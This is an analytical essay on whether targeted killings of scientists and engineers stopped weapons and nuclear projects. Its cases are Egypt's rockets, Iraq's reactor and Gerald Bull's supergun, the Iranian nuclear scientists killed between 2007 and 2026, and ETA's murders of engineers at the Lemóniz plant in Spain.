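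By 1965 some Israeli officials had begun to see advantages in leaving the aircraft engineers alone. The Austrian embassy reported that Abba Eban, who later became foreign minister, thought it would be clumsy to stop Nasser from wasting his money, because Israel was better off if Egypt built bad aircraft than if it bought good ones abroad. The same reasoning applied to rockets. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union supplied Egypt with working missiles, although the few that Egypt fired at Israel in 1973 had little or no effect.

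Egypt's rocket programme did halt, and the threats may have hastened its end or made it harder to find replacement experts. But it would most likely have failed without them. We can be fairly confident that the violence wasn't enough by itself, but much less confident that it made no difference. Oren, who drew on the Mossad's own history, finds its role "far from clear".

### Yahya el-Meshad and Iraq's reactor

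In June 1980 someone killed Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer who worked for Iraq, in a Paris hotel. France was building a research reactor near Baghdad, and el-Meshad was helping Iraq deal with its French suppliers. Many people suspect the Mossad, but no court has convicted anyone. Jordan and Whitlark write that in the same year the Mossad allegedly bombed the home and firm of an Italian engineer as a warning to other Europeans on the project.

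Work on the reactor continued after the killing. The best evidence is the Israeli air strike that destroyed the reactor a year later, in June 1981. Israel would hardly have taken that risk if it had thought the project was over.

El-Meshad's death may have caused a short delay, but it would be very difficult to detect. Iraq's security services had jailed two leading nuclear scientists a few months earlier. Iraq also went to war with Iran that September, and Iranian aircraft attacked the reactor site within days. Any of these events could have caused a slowdown in 1980.

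The weapons effort grew much larger after 1981. Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which needed neither the reactor nor an expert on it. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who later defected, said the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Other Iraqi scientists dispute much of what he has said, but UN inspectors found a very large programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

The air raid is a much more likely cause of this growth than El-Meshad's death, though the growth is sometimes cited as proof that killing scientists backfires. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argues that before the raid Iraq was drifting towards a weapons option without firmly committing to it, and that the bombing led Saddam Hussein to commit. El-Meshad's death almost certainly didn't stop Iraq's programme, and it can't be shown to have delayed it. There is also little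 reason to think that it provoked the expansion.

### Gerald Bull's supergun

Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, had wanted since the 1960s to fire satellites into space from an enormous gun. The United States and Canada supported his early experiments but lost interest. In 1988 Iraq agreed to pay for a gun with a barrel about 150 metres long, and a smaller version fired test shots the following year. On 22 March 1990 someone shot Bull dead outside his flat in Brussels, and Belgian police have never solved the case. Israel is the usual suspect, and it may have been more concerned about his work on Iraq's ballistic missiles than about the gun.

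No other programme covered here depended so heavily on one person. The gun was Bull's idea, very few people had worked on anything similar, and his company closed soon after he died. Iraq never finished the gun, so this case counts as a halt.

But customs seizures and a UN embargo would have stopped it at about the same time. Around three weeks after the murder, British customs officers seized sections of the barrel that were about to leave for Iraq, and other European countries intercepted more parts. In August, the UN imposed a trade embargo on Iraq for invading Kuwait. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of what Iraq had already received.

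If the seizures would have happened anyway, Bull's death brought the end forward by about three weeks. Otherwise, the embargo would still have cut off deliveries four and a half months after he died. The killing may have prompted the seizures by drawing attention to his business, but a British supplier had raised doubts about its order with officials as early as 1988, so the authorities could have found out about the business without the killing. The barrel sections were still on their way after his death, which suggests that Iraq had not immediately given up, though the manufacturers may just have been filling old orders.

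Bull's death was therefore probably not necessary for the halt, although it might have been sufficient. The war came too soon to show whether Iraq could have finished the gun without him. His death may have mattered more to the technology than to Iraq's programme. Bull had kept pursuing the idea for more than twenty years after his first sponsors dropped it, and he might have found another customer after the war. No government seems to have tried to build such a gun since, but that may be because any state that could afford one by 1990 could have bought missiles instead, which are easier to aim and much easier to hide.

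## Iran: two decades of attacks on nuclear scientists

The attacks on Iran's nuclear scientists are the longest campaign of this kind against one country, and probably the deadliest. They came in waves between 2007 and 2026, so researchers can examine how the programme progressed after each one. But the programme includes two kinds of work, and most of the scientists killed worked on the kind that outsiders can hardly measure.

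### Enrichment and warheads

To make a uranium bomb, a country must enrich uranium and then build a working weapon from it. Only about seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are the kind a bomb needs, and enrichment uses centrifuges to gradually remove the others. Enriching to 4%, roughly the level for a power station, leaves those seven among about 175 atoms. Enriching to 60% leaves them among about 12, and enriching to 90%, the usual level for weapons, leaves them among about eight. Uranium at 60% has therefore been through nearly all of the enrichment needed for a weapon.

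Iran has enriched uranium on an industrial scale for almost two decades, for most of that time under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. It denies ever having worked on building a warhead. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters report that US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe Iran had a warhead programme until 2003, while Israel and some experts think it secretly kept the most important parts. The programme was called the Amad Plan. Many of its staff later worked for SPND, a research organisation in Iran's defence ministry.

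Enrichment is the more mature part of Iran's nuclear programme. It uses thousands of similar machines, and many people know how to run them. Warhead work has always been smaller and more secret, and by most accounts Iran never finished it. If the research on lost expertise applies here, killing specialists should do little to slow enrichment but more to slow warhead work.

### The killings of 2007 to 2012

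Most lists of these deaths begin with Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who died in January 2007. Iranian officials said he had died of gas poisoning, and it isn't certain that anyone killed him. Attacks killed Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari in 2010, Dariush Rezaeinejad in 2011 and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in 2012. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility.

Sources disagree on the total because some cases are doubtful. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, counts six deaths before June 2025. Jordan and Whitlark count ten from 2007 onwards. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* gives five for 2010 to 2012 alone, perhaps because it includes Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who survived an attack the day Shahriari died.

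Iran expanded enrichment throughout these years. In February 2010, weeks after Alimohammadi's death, it began enriching uranium to almost 20%, up from less than 5%. It had installed about 8,600 centrifuges by then and about 19,000 by late 2013. In 2011 it put Abbasi-Davani in charge of its atomic energy organisation, so the attack on him may have helped his career.

Diplomacy stopped the programme's growth. An interim agreement in November 2013 ended enrichment to 20%, and the full deal of 2015 limited Iran to 3.67% enrichment and a small stockpile. Sanctions are more likely than the killings to have pushed Iran into negotiating, though the killings could have helped. The most recent killing was almost two years old when the interim agreement was reached, and sanctions had meanwhile cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half.

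None of this shows what happened to warhead work. Alimohammadi and Shahriari had both been leading figures in the Amad Plan, and when they died Iran must have lost some knowledge that it might have used later. But if US intelligence is right, Iran had stopped trying to build a warhead more than six years before their deaths, so there was no ongoing work for the killings to delay.

By contrast, Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said in 2025 that Iran "would have had a bomb a long time ago" without the repeated setbacks, according to *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by Arab News. His claim covers sabotage as well as killings. A computer virus that Israel and the United States reportedly developed together, for instance, had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges by the early 2010s. Lawfare's review of the book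 *Target Tehran* describes the covert campaign as a strategy of "death by a thousand cuts", which makes it hard to credit any one action with the delay. Zarka's claim also assumes that Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb, which US intelligence doubted.

### Fakhrizadeh and the law of December 2020

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the Amad Plan and founded SPND, was murdered on 27 November 2020, and Iran again blamed Israel. Because of his role, his murder came closer than the earlier killings to removing the programme's leadership.

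Four days later Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to resume enriching uranium to 20% and to produce at least 120 kg a year at that level. The law also required the government to restrict inspections if other countries did not lift sanctions. Iran resumed enriching to 20% in January 2021. In April, days after sabotage at its main enrichment plant, it enriched uranium to 60% for the first time.

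The murder sped up the vote and made the bill harder to oppose, but this is a less clear case of violence backfiring than it looks. Members had introduced the bill in August, before the murder. Iran had been breaking the limits in the 2015 deal since 2019, the year after President Trump withdrew the United States from it, and had a reason to build up its bargaining position before Joe Biden took office in January. President Hassan Rouhani's government objected that the law would damage diplomacy but had to carry it out. Some increase in enrichment would probably have come without the killing, though perhaps later or with more inspections left in place.

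Fakhrizadeh specialised in warheads, while the law concerned enrichment. His killing may therefore have weakened the warhead work, which had officially ended, and helped to speed up enrichment, which was still under way.

Iran's uranium enrichment then kept growing for more than four years. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) found that the country's capacity to produce weapon-grade uranium was still rising in November 2024. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

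SPND's research also continued. Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *Killing the 'brain trust'* that from 2023 the CIA gathered intelligence that SPND was exploring faster ways to build a nuclear weapon in case Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, lifted his religious ban on such weapons. The CIA thought a crude device would take about six months, but neither it nor the Mossad believed that Iran had begun to build a bomb. Lova Rinel, an analyst at a Paris think tank, told the Associated Press that Fakhrizadeh's death had delayed the programme, "but they still have a program. So it doesn't work". The delay is plausible, but no public evidence establishes how long it was.

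### June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day war against Iran, which the United States later joined. In the first minutes Israeli strikes hit the homes of several leading nuclear scientists. Abbasi-Davani was among the dead. Unlike before, Israel immediately claimed responsibility and stated its aims.

The Israeli army said that nine scientists had died in the opening wave, and later published a list of 11 names. Zarka said at least 14 had died. The Institute for Science and International Security found 19 names by adding eight from Iranian media to the army's 11. It could not connect any of the eight to SPND or the Amad Plan, though little information about them was available. One was the wife of a man on the army's list. Another was an AI specialist who died of injuries after an explosion in a building across from his home, and may not have been a target. Reports conflict on whether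 one victim was an engineer or a scholar of international relations.

Eleven is therefore the best-supported count of people Israel targeted for their weapons work, and the figure of 19 almost certainly includes some bystanders. Reporting from Iran was so difficult that journalists for PBS's *Strike on Iran* could at first confirm only about five names.

The strikes also killed many other people. The Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes, including a two-month-old baby. One scientist, Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, was out when a strike killed his 17-year-old son. He went to relatives for the mourning ceremony and died there on the last day of the war, in a strike that killed 15 civilians.

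### Why these killings might matter more

The Institute makes the best case that 2025 was different. It accepts that Iran coped with the earlier deaths, which came one or two at a time, but gives several reasons why recovery may now take much longer.

All 11 victims on the army's list had worked for or with SPND, at least six of them as senior managers, and nine had taken part in the Amad Plan. Their average age was 60. Iran is thought to have last worked on a warhead at full scale under Amad, so hardly anyone much younger can have the same experience. Overlapping roles protected the programme less than usual because several people with the same skill died at once.

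The Institute says Israel also destroyed a copy of the Amad Plan's archive, along with laboratories that probably held other data. Al Majalla says only that the building may have contained a copy, and other copies could exist. When Amad's leaders met in 2003 to decide how to shrink the project, Alimohammadi and Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi urged their colleagues to document everything they had done. Both men later died in attacks, Tehranchi in 2025.

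During the war, Israel also threatened possible successors, warning a much larger group of scientists over social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. It offered rewards to informants, so a recruit would have to fear both an attack and a colleague who might report the project.

Lastly, the Institute argues that Iran was so worried about leaks that probably only a few people knew the latest work and how all the parts were meant to fit together. David Albright, who runs the Institute and once worked as a UN inspector, told Reuters that "everyone agrees knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed".

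This argument is serious and fits what is known about secret programmes, but the evidence on what the dead men knew is weak. Much of it comes from the Israeli army, unnamed Western officials and an archive that Israel stole in 2018, which describes work from more than twenty years ago. Outsiders cannot tell whether the men had since taught their successors, and the claim that only a few people understood the whole is inferred from Iran's secrecy.

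### Why Iran might recover anyway

Iranian officials answered that others would take over, and one said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five scientists, said the loss had "created a gap" that the university could fill, but that doing so would take time. Both had reasons to sound confident, so the president's admission of a gap is more credible than the official's claim.

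Two months before he died, Abbasi-Davani said that Iran had spread its nuclear knowledge across universities and research centres throughout the country. The Institute's findings support him, since ten of the 11 men on the army's list had university posts. The Institute describes those universities as a recruiting pool for the secret work. Men who had taught for decades may have passed on much of what they knew, although they are unlikely to have taught the most secret parts in lectures.

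Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on nuclear proliferation, told the Associated Press that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would manage eventually. Israel's planning also suggests that Iran had substitutes. Its analysts listed the 100 most important nuclear scientists in Iran, then cut the list to about a dozen, leaving out nearly 90 they had considered important.

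Iran might also get help from abroad. At least three of the 11 had earned doctorates in Russia. Al Majalla reports that scientists connected to SPND secretly visited Russian military research institutions at least twice in 2024, and expects the killings to make outside help more attractive to Iran. But a foreign government would have to be willing to provide that help, and no public evidence shows that Russia has agreed to help with a warhead.

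Jordan and Whitlark add that thousands more scientists may be working in Iran. This point is stronger for enrichment than for warheads, because most of those scientists have presumably never worked on a weapon. The two sides are partly talking about different groups of people. Iran can clearly replace centrifuge experts and can probably replace warhead experts too, but replacing warhead experts would take longer, and the new people would have to repeat some of the old mistakes.

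According to the "uninvention" argument, a complete loss of the skill would require a much longer break, and nothing suggests that Iran has had one. Protecting the surviving scientists could still harm the programme over time. Al Majalla reports that Iran moved them and their families to guarded villas and replaced those who taught. Keeping these experts away from students may protect them, but it also makes it harder to train the next generation.

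### The effect on Iran's motives

Jordan and Whitlark warn that killing scientists may also make a government want the bomb more, partly by strengthening its support at home. Well before the 2025 war, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and Milani argued in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that the killings make the nuclear danger harder to reduce, because reducing it requires scientists to cooperate across borders. The 2015 deal gives their argument some support, since a nuclear engineer who led Iran's atomic agency negotiated much of the deal's technical content with the US energy secretary, a physicist.

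European governments reached a similar conclusion in June 2025. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, argued for a negotiated settlement, telling parliament that strikes could not destroy Iran's knowledge or "any regime ambition" to use it for a weapon.

When a country has not decided to build a bomb, its motive can matter more than its know-how. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its leaders have a 5% chance each year of ordering one, and that building it then takes six months. The chance of a finished bomb within five years is about 21%, because the order has to come in the first four and a half years. If killing scientists adds a year to the work, the order has to come in the first three and a half years, and the chance falls to about 16%. But if the killings also raise the yearly chance of an order to 7%, the chance of a finished bomb rises to about 22%. In this example, a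 rise in the yearly chance from 5% to about 6.4% is enough to cancel the year's delay.

No one can measure Iran's intentions precisely, but there are signs that they have hardened. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly failed to deter major attacks, and that between 2023 and 2025 the country became less secure as its capability grew. Iranian leaders could conclude from this either that only a finished weapon would deter attacks or that getting closer to one invites them. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (September 2026) judged that Iran's case for building a weapon might be growing.

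US intelligence agencies believe the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wants a bomb much more than his father did, according to a New York Times report cited by Mamaev (2026) for the Russian state outlet Vesti. The scientists' deaths are unlikely to be the main reason, because American and Israeli forces killed his father, who had banned nuclear weapons, at the start of a second war in February 2026, and had been bombing the country's military and nuclear sites.

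### The killings of 2026

That war began on 28 February. The first strikes killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the chairman of SPND. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, said they also killed a former chairman, Reza Mozaffari-Nia. *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (Iran International, 2026) reports that a strike four weeks later killed SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and members of his family.

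By then Israel was also targeting less prominent people. *Before winding down the war*, a CNN report by Salem and Shalev, describes the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, a young nuclear scientist known only for a few research papers. An Israeli security source told CNN that the targets included scientists, libraries and laboratories "and also the ranks that could replace them".

Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons expert in Geneva, anticipated this problem in June 2025. He asked where the killing would stop if its purpose was to frighten people away from the work, and whether it would reach physics students. The wider list of targets suggests that Israel did not think the 2025 killings had been enough. SPND still had a chairman and a research programme eight months after losing its most senior scientists, although their successors may not have been as capable.

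### Why nobody can isolate the effect

The estimates of the damage look contradictory:

| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Zarka | June 2025 | Set back "quite a number of years" | The killings | Arab News |
| US intelligence | Before June 2025 | 3 to 6 months to a bomb | Iran's capability before the war | Slattery and colleagues |
| US intelligence | After June 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | 9 to 12 months to a bomb | Everything Iran had lost | Slattery and colleagues |
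| Israeli, American and IAEA officials | Published January 2026 | Set back by years | The whole 2025 campaign | Mekhennet and colleagues |
| Nicole Grajewski, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris | Spring 2026 | 1 to 2 years to a weapon | A rapid effort after the war | Salem and Shalev |

Part of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. Rebuilding an industry with thousands of centrifuges could take years, while making a single crude bomb from uranium that Iran already has might take months. By the American figures, the bombing and killings in the 2025 war together added about six months to the quickest route to a bomb.

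The bombing in the same weeks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, describes satellite images of destroyed uranium-processing plants and damage to the factory that made centrifuges. To separate the effect of the killings from that of the bombing, an analyst would have to know how long Iran would have needed to recover if it had lost the plants but kept the scientists.

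Even a perfect estimate of the total would not settle this, because the two kinds of work can go on at the same time. Much of a warhead can be ready before the uranium is, so the time to a bomb depends mainly on whichever takes longer. Call the time for enrichment *E* and the time for the warhead *W*. Then, roughly:

time to a bomb = the larger of *E* and *W*

Suppose that before the war *E* was one month and *W* was five, so a bomb would have taken five months, and that afterwards it would take ten. An outsider who knows only these overall times can't tell how much of the delay the killings caused. If the bombing raised *E* to six months and the killings raised *W* to ten, a bomb would have taken only six months with the scientists alive. If the bombing raised *E* to ten and the killings raised *W* to seven, the killings slowed the warhead by two months but didn't delay the bomb.

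If the killings damaged Iran's warhead work, the damage may stay hidden while the country is short of enrichment plants and matter only once it has rebuilt them. Someone who concludes today that the killings achieved nothing could therefore turn out to be wrong.

The 2026 war comes a little closer to separating the effect of killing scientists from that of bombing plants, because most of the enrichment plants were already out of action. Two months of fighting killed the head of SPND and its head of research, but the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb did not change. The analysts may have thought these deaths added little delay. But Reuters' sources attributed the unchanged estimate partly to the campaign's focus on conventional military targets, and Reuters also reported that the killings may have set Iran back further than the estimates suggest. Albright thinks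 they have made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. An estimate in months would not capture that, since a team can finish on time and still get the design wrong.

### The programme in late 2026

Enrichment appears to have stopped at the plants known to have been operating in June 2025, because bombs wrecked the machines. Whether it has started anywhere else is unknown. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, which Iran declared the day before the 2025 war. The IAEA had planned to inspect it on the day the war began, and still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

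Iran ended an agreement on inspections in November 2025 and has not let the IAEA return to any of the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the agency's board met in November 2026. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the board that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

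That stockpile, 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA believes much of it survived but cannot verify this. In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said the country would not send "a single atom" of it abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). Large-scale fighting had mostly ended by then, but there was no peace settlement.

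An official of Iran's atomic energy organisation said in September that the country would not give up a peaceful nuclear programme because of attacks on its sites and scientists, according to the state media report *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (Press TV, 2026). Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thinks "the capability is largely still there", as quoted in *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (Ynet, 2026).

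The American estimate from May is that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb after deciding to do so. This assumes that Iran can still reach its uranium and that enough people remain who know how to make a bomb from it. Outsiders cannot confirm either assumption without inspections.

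## The Lemóniz nuclear plant: killings during a mass protest

The Lemóniz nuclear power station, on the coast of Spain's Basque Country, is the case most often cited as a success for a militant group. ETA murdered two of the plant's senior engineers, in 1981 and 1982, and it never produced any electricity. Terrorism has generally failed to achieve its aims, so either Lemóniz is an exception or something else stopped the project. Other possible causes include huge peaceful protests, a dispute between two governments and a slump in demand for power.

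### Protests and bombs, 1972 to 1980

Iberduero, an electricity company with mostly Basque shareholders, began building the plant in 1972, under Francisco Franco's dictatorship. It planned two 930-megawatt reactors within about 20 km of Bilbao. Opponents complained that the dictatorship had imposed the plant on them, and that it was being built on land zoned for rural use without the proper local licence.

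Iberduero wanted four nuclear plants in the Basque Country and neighbouring Navarre, and peaceful opposition had already stopped one of them. *La central nuclear de Lemoiz y la formación del ecologismo vasco (1972-1987)* (Serra Riera, 2026) describes how residents of Deba, a coastal town, collected signatures and organised talks against the project there. The town council joined them in 1974. The provincial government then commissioned a study and, based on its findings, opposed the plant in 1976. Iberduero withdrew without anyone being killed, but it had not started building at Deba, so it had much less to lose than at Lemóniz.

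Construction at Lemóniz continued through some of the largest anti-nuclear protests in the world. Newspapers reported at least 30,000 marchers in August 1976 and at least 150,000 in July 1977, though they probably exaggerated. Estimates for a march in March 1978 range from the provincial government's 6,000 to the organisers' 250,000. Not all Basques opposed the plant. In a 1981 poll, 37% wanted to stop it permanently and another 37% would let it operate, most of them only under conditions such as Basque public control. The rest did not know or did not answer.

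ETA joined the opposition to the plant in 1977, although a document it published in 1960 had suggested that nuclear power could make the Basque Country independent in energy. *El abrazo del oso* (López Romo, 2025) counts 246 attacks in ETA's campaign against Lemóniz up to 1982, mostly on the company's electrical equipment. In March 1978, a bomb at the plant killed two workers and injured 14 people. A caller had given ten minutes' warning, too little time to alert the staff, according to the press report *ETA reivindica el criminal atentado de Lemoniz*. Another bomb killed a third worker in June 1979.

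ETA regarded these three deaths as unintended, so they were not targeted killings in the sense used here. They did not stop the project. At the end of 1980 the Spanish government authorised the plant to store nuclear fuel, and the protesters believed it was about to start up.

### The murders of Ryan and Pascual

In late January 1981 ETA kidnapped José María Ryan, the chief engineer at Lemóniz, and gave the authorities a week to begin demolishing the plant. Ten thousand people marched in Bilbao to demand his release. ETA killed him on 6 February. Basques responded with a general strike, the first against ETA according to the encyclopedia of Eusko Ikaskuntza, the Basque studies society. About 40,000 people demonstrated in Vitoria, the seat of the Basque government.

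Iberduero announced it was temporarily suspending work because of the murder. NZPA-Reuter's *Power company bows to terrorist demand* reported that ETA had described the killing as the start of a campaign against the company's senior staff. Iberduero then waited for the Basque parliament to say whether it should continue. The Basque government wanted a referendum, but Madrid refused, arguing that energy policy was a matter for central government. On 22 March 1982, after five weeks of talks, the two governments and the company agreed that the Basque government would manage the plant while Iberduero continued to own it.

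ETA murdered Ángel Pascual, Ryan's successor, on 5 May 1982, the day the new public management company was created. His son, who was with him when he died, said Pascual had received as many as three letters threatening him if he stayed in his job. Arozamena Ayala recounts in *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant* that both governments said Lemóniz would go ahead, but the workforce dispersed and work stopped completely.

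The Spanish government then took over the work. On 27 August it issued an emergency decree, which the official gazette published the following week (BOE, 1982). The decree, *Real Decreto-ley 12/1982, de 27 de agosto* (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, 1982), referred to the owner's "grave difficulties" in continuing and put a council with a government majority in charge of finishing the first reactor and starting it up.

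The council never did so. In October the Socialist Party won a national election after promising a moratorium on nuclear construction, and Felipe González's new government left the site idle. In 1984 the moratorium formally covered both reactors, and a law passed at the end of 1994 made their closure permanent.

### Why work stopped in 1981 and 1982

The timing is the best evidence that the killings stopped work. Construction had continued through years of demonstrations, lawsuits and bombs, but it stopped within days of Ryan's death, and Iberduero gave the murder as its reason. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists*, written days after Pascual's murder, reported that employees had abandoned their jobs under threat and stayed away until the week before the article.

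Intimidation explains this much better than lost expertise does. Iberduero found a successor to Ryan, and many other engineers in Spain knew this type of reactor. Spanish companies had ordered six similar reactors together, two each for Lemóniz, Almaraz and Ascó. But Iberduero lacked people who would take the risk of working at Lemóniz.

Fear was probably not the only reason the first stoppage lasted so long. The Basque Nationalist Party, which led the regional government, had called for a referendum as early as 1977, so the dispute with Madrid began before Ryan's death. Iberduero also said it had lost more than $400 million in 1981, on top of the $2 billion it had already spent, and it had not ruled out nationalisation as a way to get rid of the plant. A company in that position might wait for a political settlement even if its staff were willing to return.

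The second stoppage is easier to explain, because the governments had settled their dispute and employees had only just been due back when ETA killed Pascual. Neither weak demand for electricity nor a six-year-old protest movement can explain why everyone left that week. The killings therefore almost certainly stopped the work in both years, even if politics lengthened the first interruption.

ETA had not coerced either government by this point. The August decree, issued nearly four months after Pascual's death, committed the state to finishing the first reactor. We can't know whether the state would have finished it, because it would still have needed workers and ways to protect them, and the Socialists took office only a few months later.

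### Why the plant never opened

The moratorium halted five reactors in all. Revuelta Alonso (2024), in *Pasado, presente y posibles futuros de la energía nuclear en España*, gives their condition, and CNMC's *Acuerdo por el que se aprueba el cálculo de los importes pendientes* (2015), a document from Spain's competition and markets regulator, gives the compensation that the 1994 law set for their owners:

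| Reactors | How much was built | Situation before or at the moratorium | Killings | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemóniz 1 and 2 | 100% and 90% | Attacks had stopped work | Five | €2,273 million |
| Valdecaballeros 1 and 2 | 80% and 70% | Regional authorities opposed the plant | None known | €2,044 million |
| Trillo 2 | Probably little, given the compensation | The owners had suspended work | None known | €66 million |

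Histories of the moratorium report no killings at Valdecaballeros or Trillo. Fernández, Cuevas and Vergara (2021), in *Controversia nuclear en España*, treat ETA's violence and unusually strong public opposition as the two factors that set Lemóniz apart from the other halted plants. Three of the five reactors therefore ended without any killings, and two of those were mostly built, so a government could abandon an expensive, half-finished nuclear plant in 1984 without being afraid of ETA.

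The government had other reasons for the moratorium. The oil crises of the 1970s had hurt industry, and demand for electricity fell short of what planners had expected. Reactors could take a decade to build, so higher interest costs hit them especially hard. The government's new energy plan cut the target for nuclear capacity to about 7,500 megawatts, 40% below the 1978 plan. González later also cited safety and radioactive waste. He did not mention ETA, though a prime minister would have been reluctant to admit giving in to it.

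This comparison is the best argument that Lemóniz would have closed anyway. But the moratorium applied to reactors still under construction, and Lemóniz 1 might have been finished by then if the killings had not interrupted work on it. The four reactors at Almaraz and Ascó, ordered together with the Lemóniz pair, all went into service and were still running in 2024. The first of them started in 1981, the year Ryan was murdered.

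If Lemóniz had kept to a similar schedule, González would have inherited at least one working reactor when he took office in December 1982, 22 months after Ryan died. His government did not close operating reactors. It also let two unfinished ones, Vandellós 2 and Trillo 1, go ahead after Catalan and German authorities objected to stopping them, and neither entered service until the late 1980s. Finishing those two while abandoning an essentially complete reactor is odd on purely economic grounds. The Basque government supported Lemóniz by 1982, so without the violence the plant might have had the kind of regional backing that helped save Vandellós 2.

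Even if Ryan had lived, the first reactor might not have opened on time. The 1982 decree referred to finishing the works, so the "100%" figure may be slightly too high. The demand for a referendum could have delayed the start. González might also have treated a reactor so close to Bilbao differently from the others, particularly if ETA had kept threatening the people who ran it.

Writers on the case disagree about why the plant was stopped. Fernández and colleagues describe one interpretation in which public rejection closed the plant and ETA only delayed the project. The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College, also credits the citizens' campaign with ending construction. But a delay may have been enough to stop the plant. The formula for delay assumes that the sponsor still wants the result when work resumes, and at Lemóniz the government changed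 during the stoppage.

The protests probably had their greatest effect through that change of government. Marches alone had not stopped construction, but widespread opposition to nuclear power made a moratorium an attractive promise for the Socialists. The Socialists would very likely have won in 1982 anyway, because the governing party was collapsing for reasons that had little to do with energy. If they had lost, the state might have kept trying to open the plant.

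The killings were therefore probably part of the reason the first reactor never opened, because they kept it unfinished until a government that did not want it came to power, but they were not sufficient by themselves. The case is weaker for the second reactor, which was still a tenth short of completion and which the moratorium might have stopped anyway. The evidence does not establish that ETA closed Lemóniz, though it is also too simple to say that the plant would have failed without the murders.

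### What the killings did to the protest movement

The anti-nuclear movement got what it wanted at Lemóniz but was damaged by ETA's involvement. López Romo examined reports of 72 demonstrations between 1976 and 1982 and found slogans supporting ETA or its attacks at 42 of them. Some marchers tried to drown out these slogans with other chants. The movement's organisations never collectively condemned ETA in public, and they published death notices for ETA members who had died attacking the project or the company.

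Activists left the anti-nuclear movement after Ryan's murder. One was José Ramón Recalde, a lawyer for the main citizens' commission, who came to think ETA was a worse pollutant than nuclear power. He still believed that ETA had closed the plant. Because he had no wish to flatter ETA, his opinion is more interesting than its supporters' similar boasts, but it is still only an opinion. Javier Olaverri, an anti-nuclear member of the Basque parliament, said after the killing that the movement had never been in a worse position to defend its ideas.

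López Romo thinks the murders reduced turnout at demonstrations, and they may well have, but the biggest fall came before them. Newspapers reported that 60,000 people marched in Bilbao in April 1979 and that the largest protest of 1980 drew only 10,000. A march in August 1981, six months after Ryan's death, drew between 10,000 and 20,000. The earlier bombings may have put people off, but so may the police. In June 1979 a civil guard shot dead Gladys del Estal, a 23-year-old protester, at an authorised gathering in Tudela, and a court later convicted him of causing her death through recklessness.

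This makes it hard to say whether ETA helped or hindered the peaceful campaign overall. ETA delayed the plant until a more sympathetic government took office, but it also drove away people who might have made the political case against Lemóniz. Opponents of the plants at Deba and Valdecaballeros won without losing potential supporters in this way, although Iberduero had not begun construction at Deba and economic conditions helped the campaign at Valdecaballeros.

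### ETA's aims and Spain's other reactors

ETA and its supporters celebrated the closure as a great victory, and López Romo writes that it persuaded them that violence could succeed where demonstrations had not. ETA went on to target other projects. Around 1990, it attacked a project to build a motorway through the Leizarán valley, and the authorities changed the route. In 2008, it murdered Inaxio Uria, the owner of a firm working on a high-speed railway in the Basque Country, but construction continued. Lemóniz is the most famous of the three campaigns, partly because its result was the most complete.

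The killings did not bring ETA closer to an independent Basque state. The group killed more than 800 people before it ended its armed campaign in 2011 and dissolved in 2018, and the Basque Country is still part of Spain.

The murders also did not end nuclear power in the rest of Spain, where seven working reactors still supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2024. France, across the border from the Basque Country, got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Spain* says that the Spanish government elected in 2011 removed the moratorium, but no company has since built a new plant.

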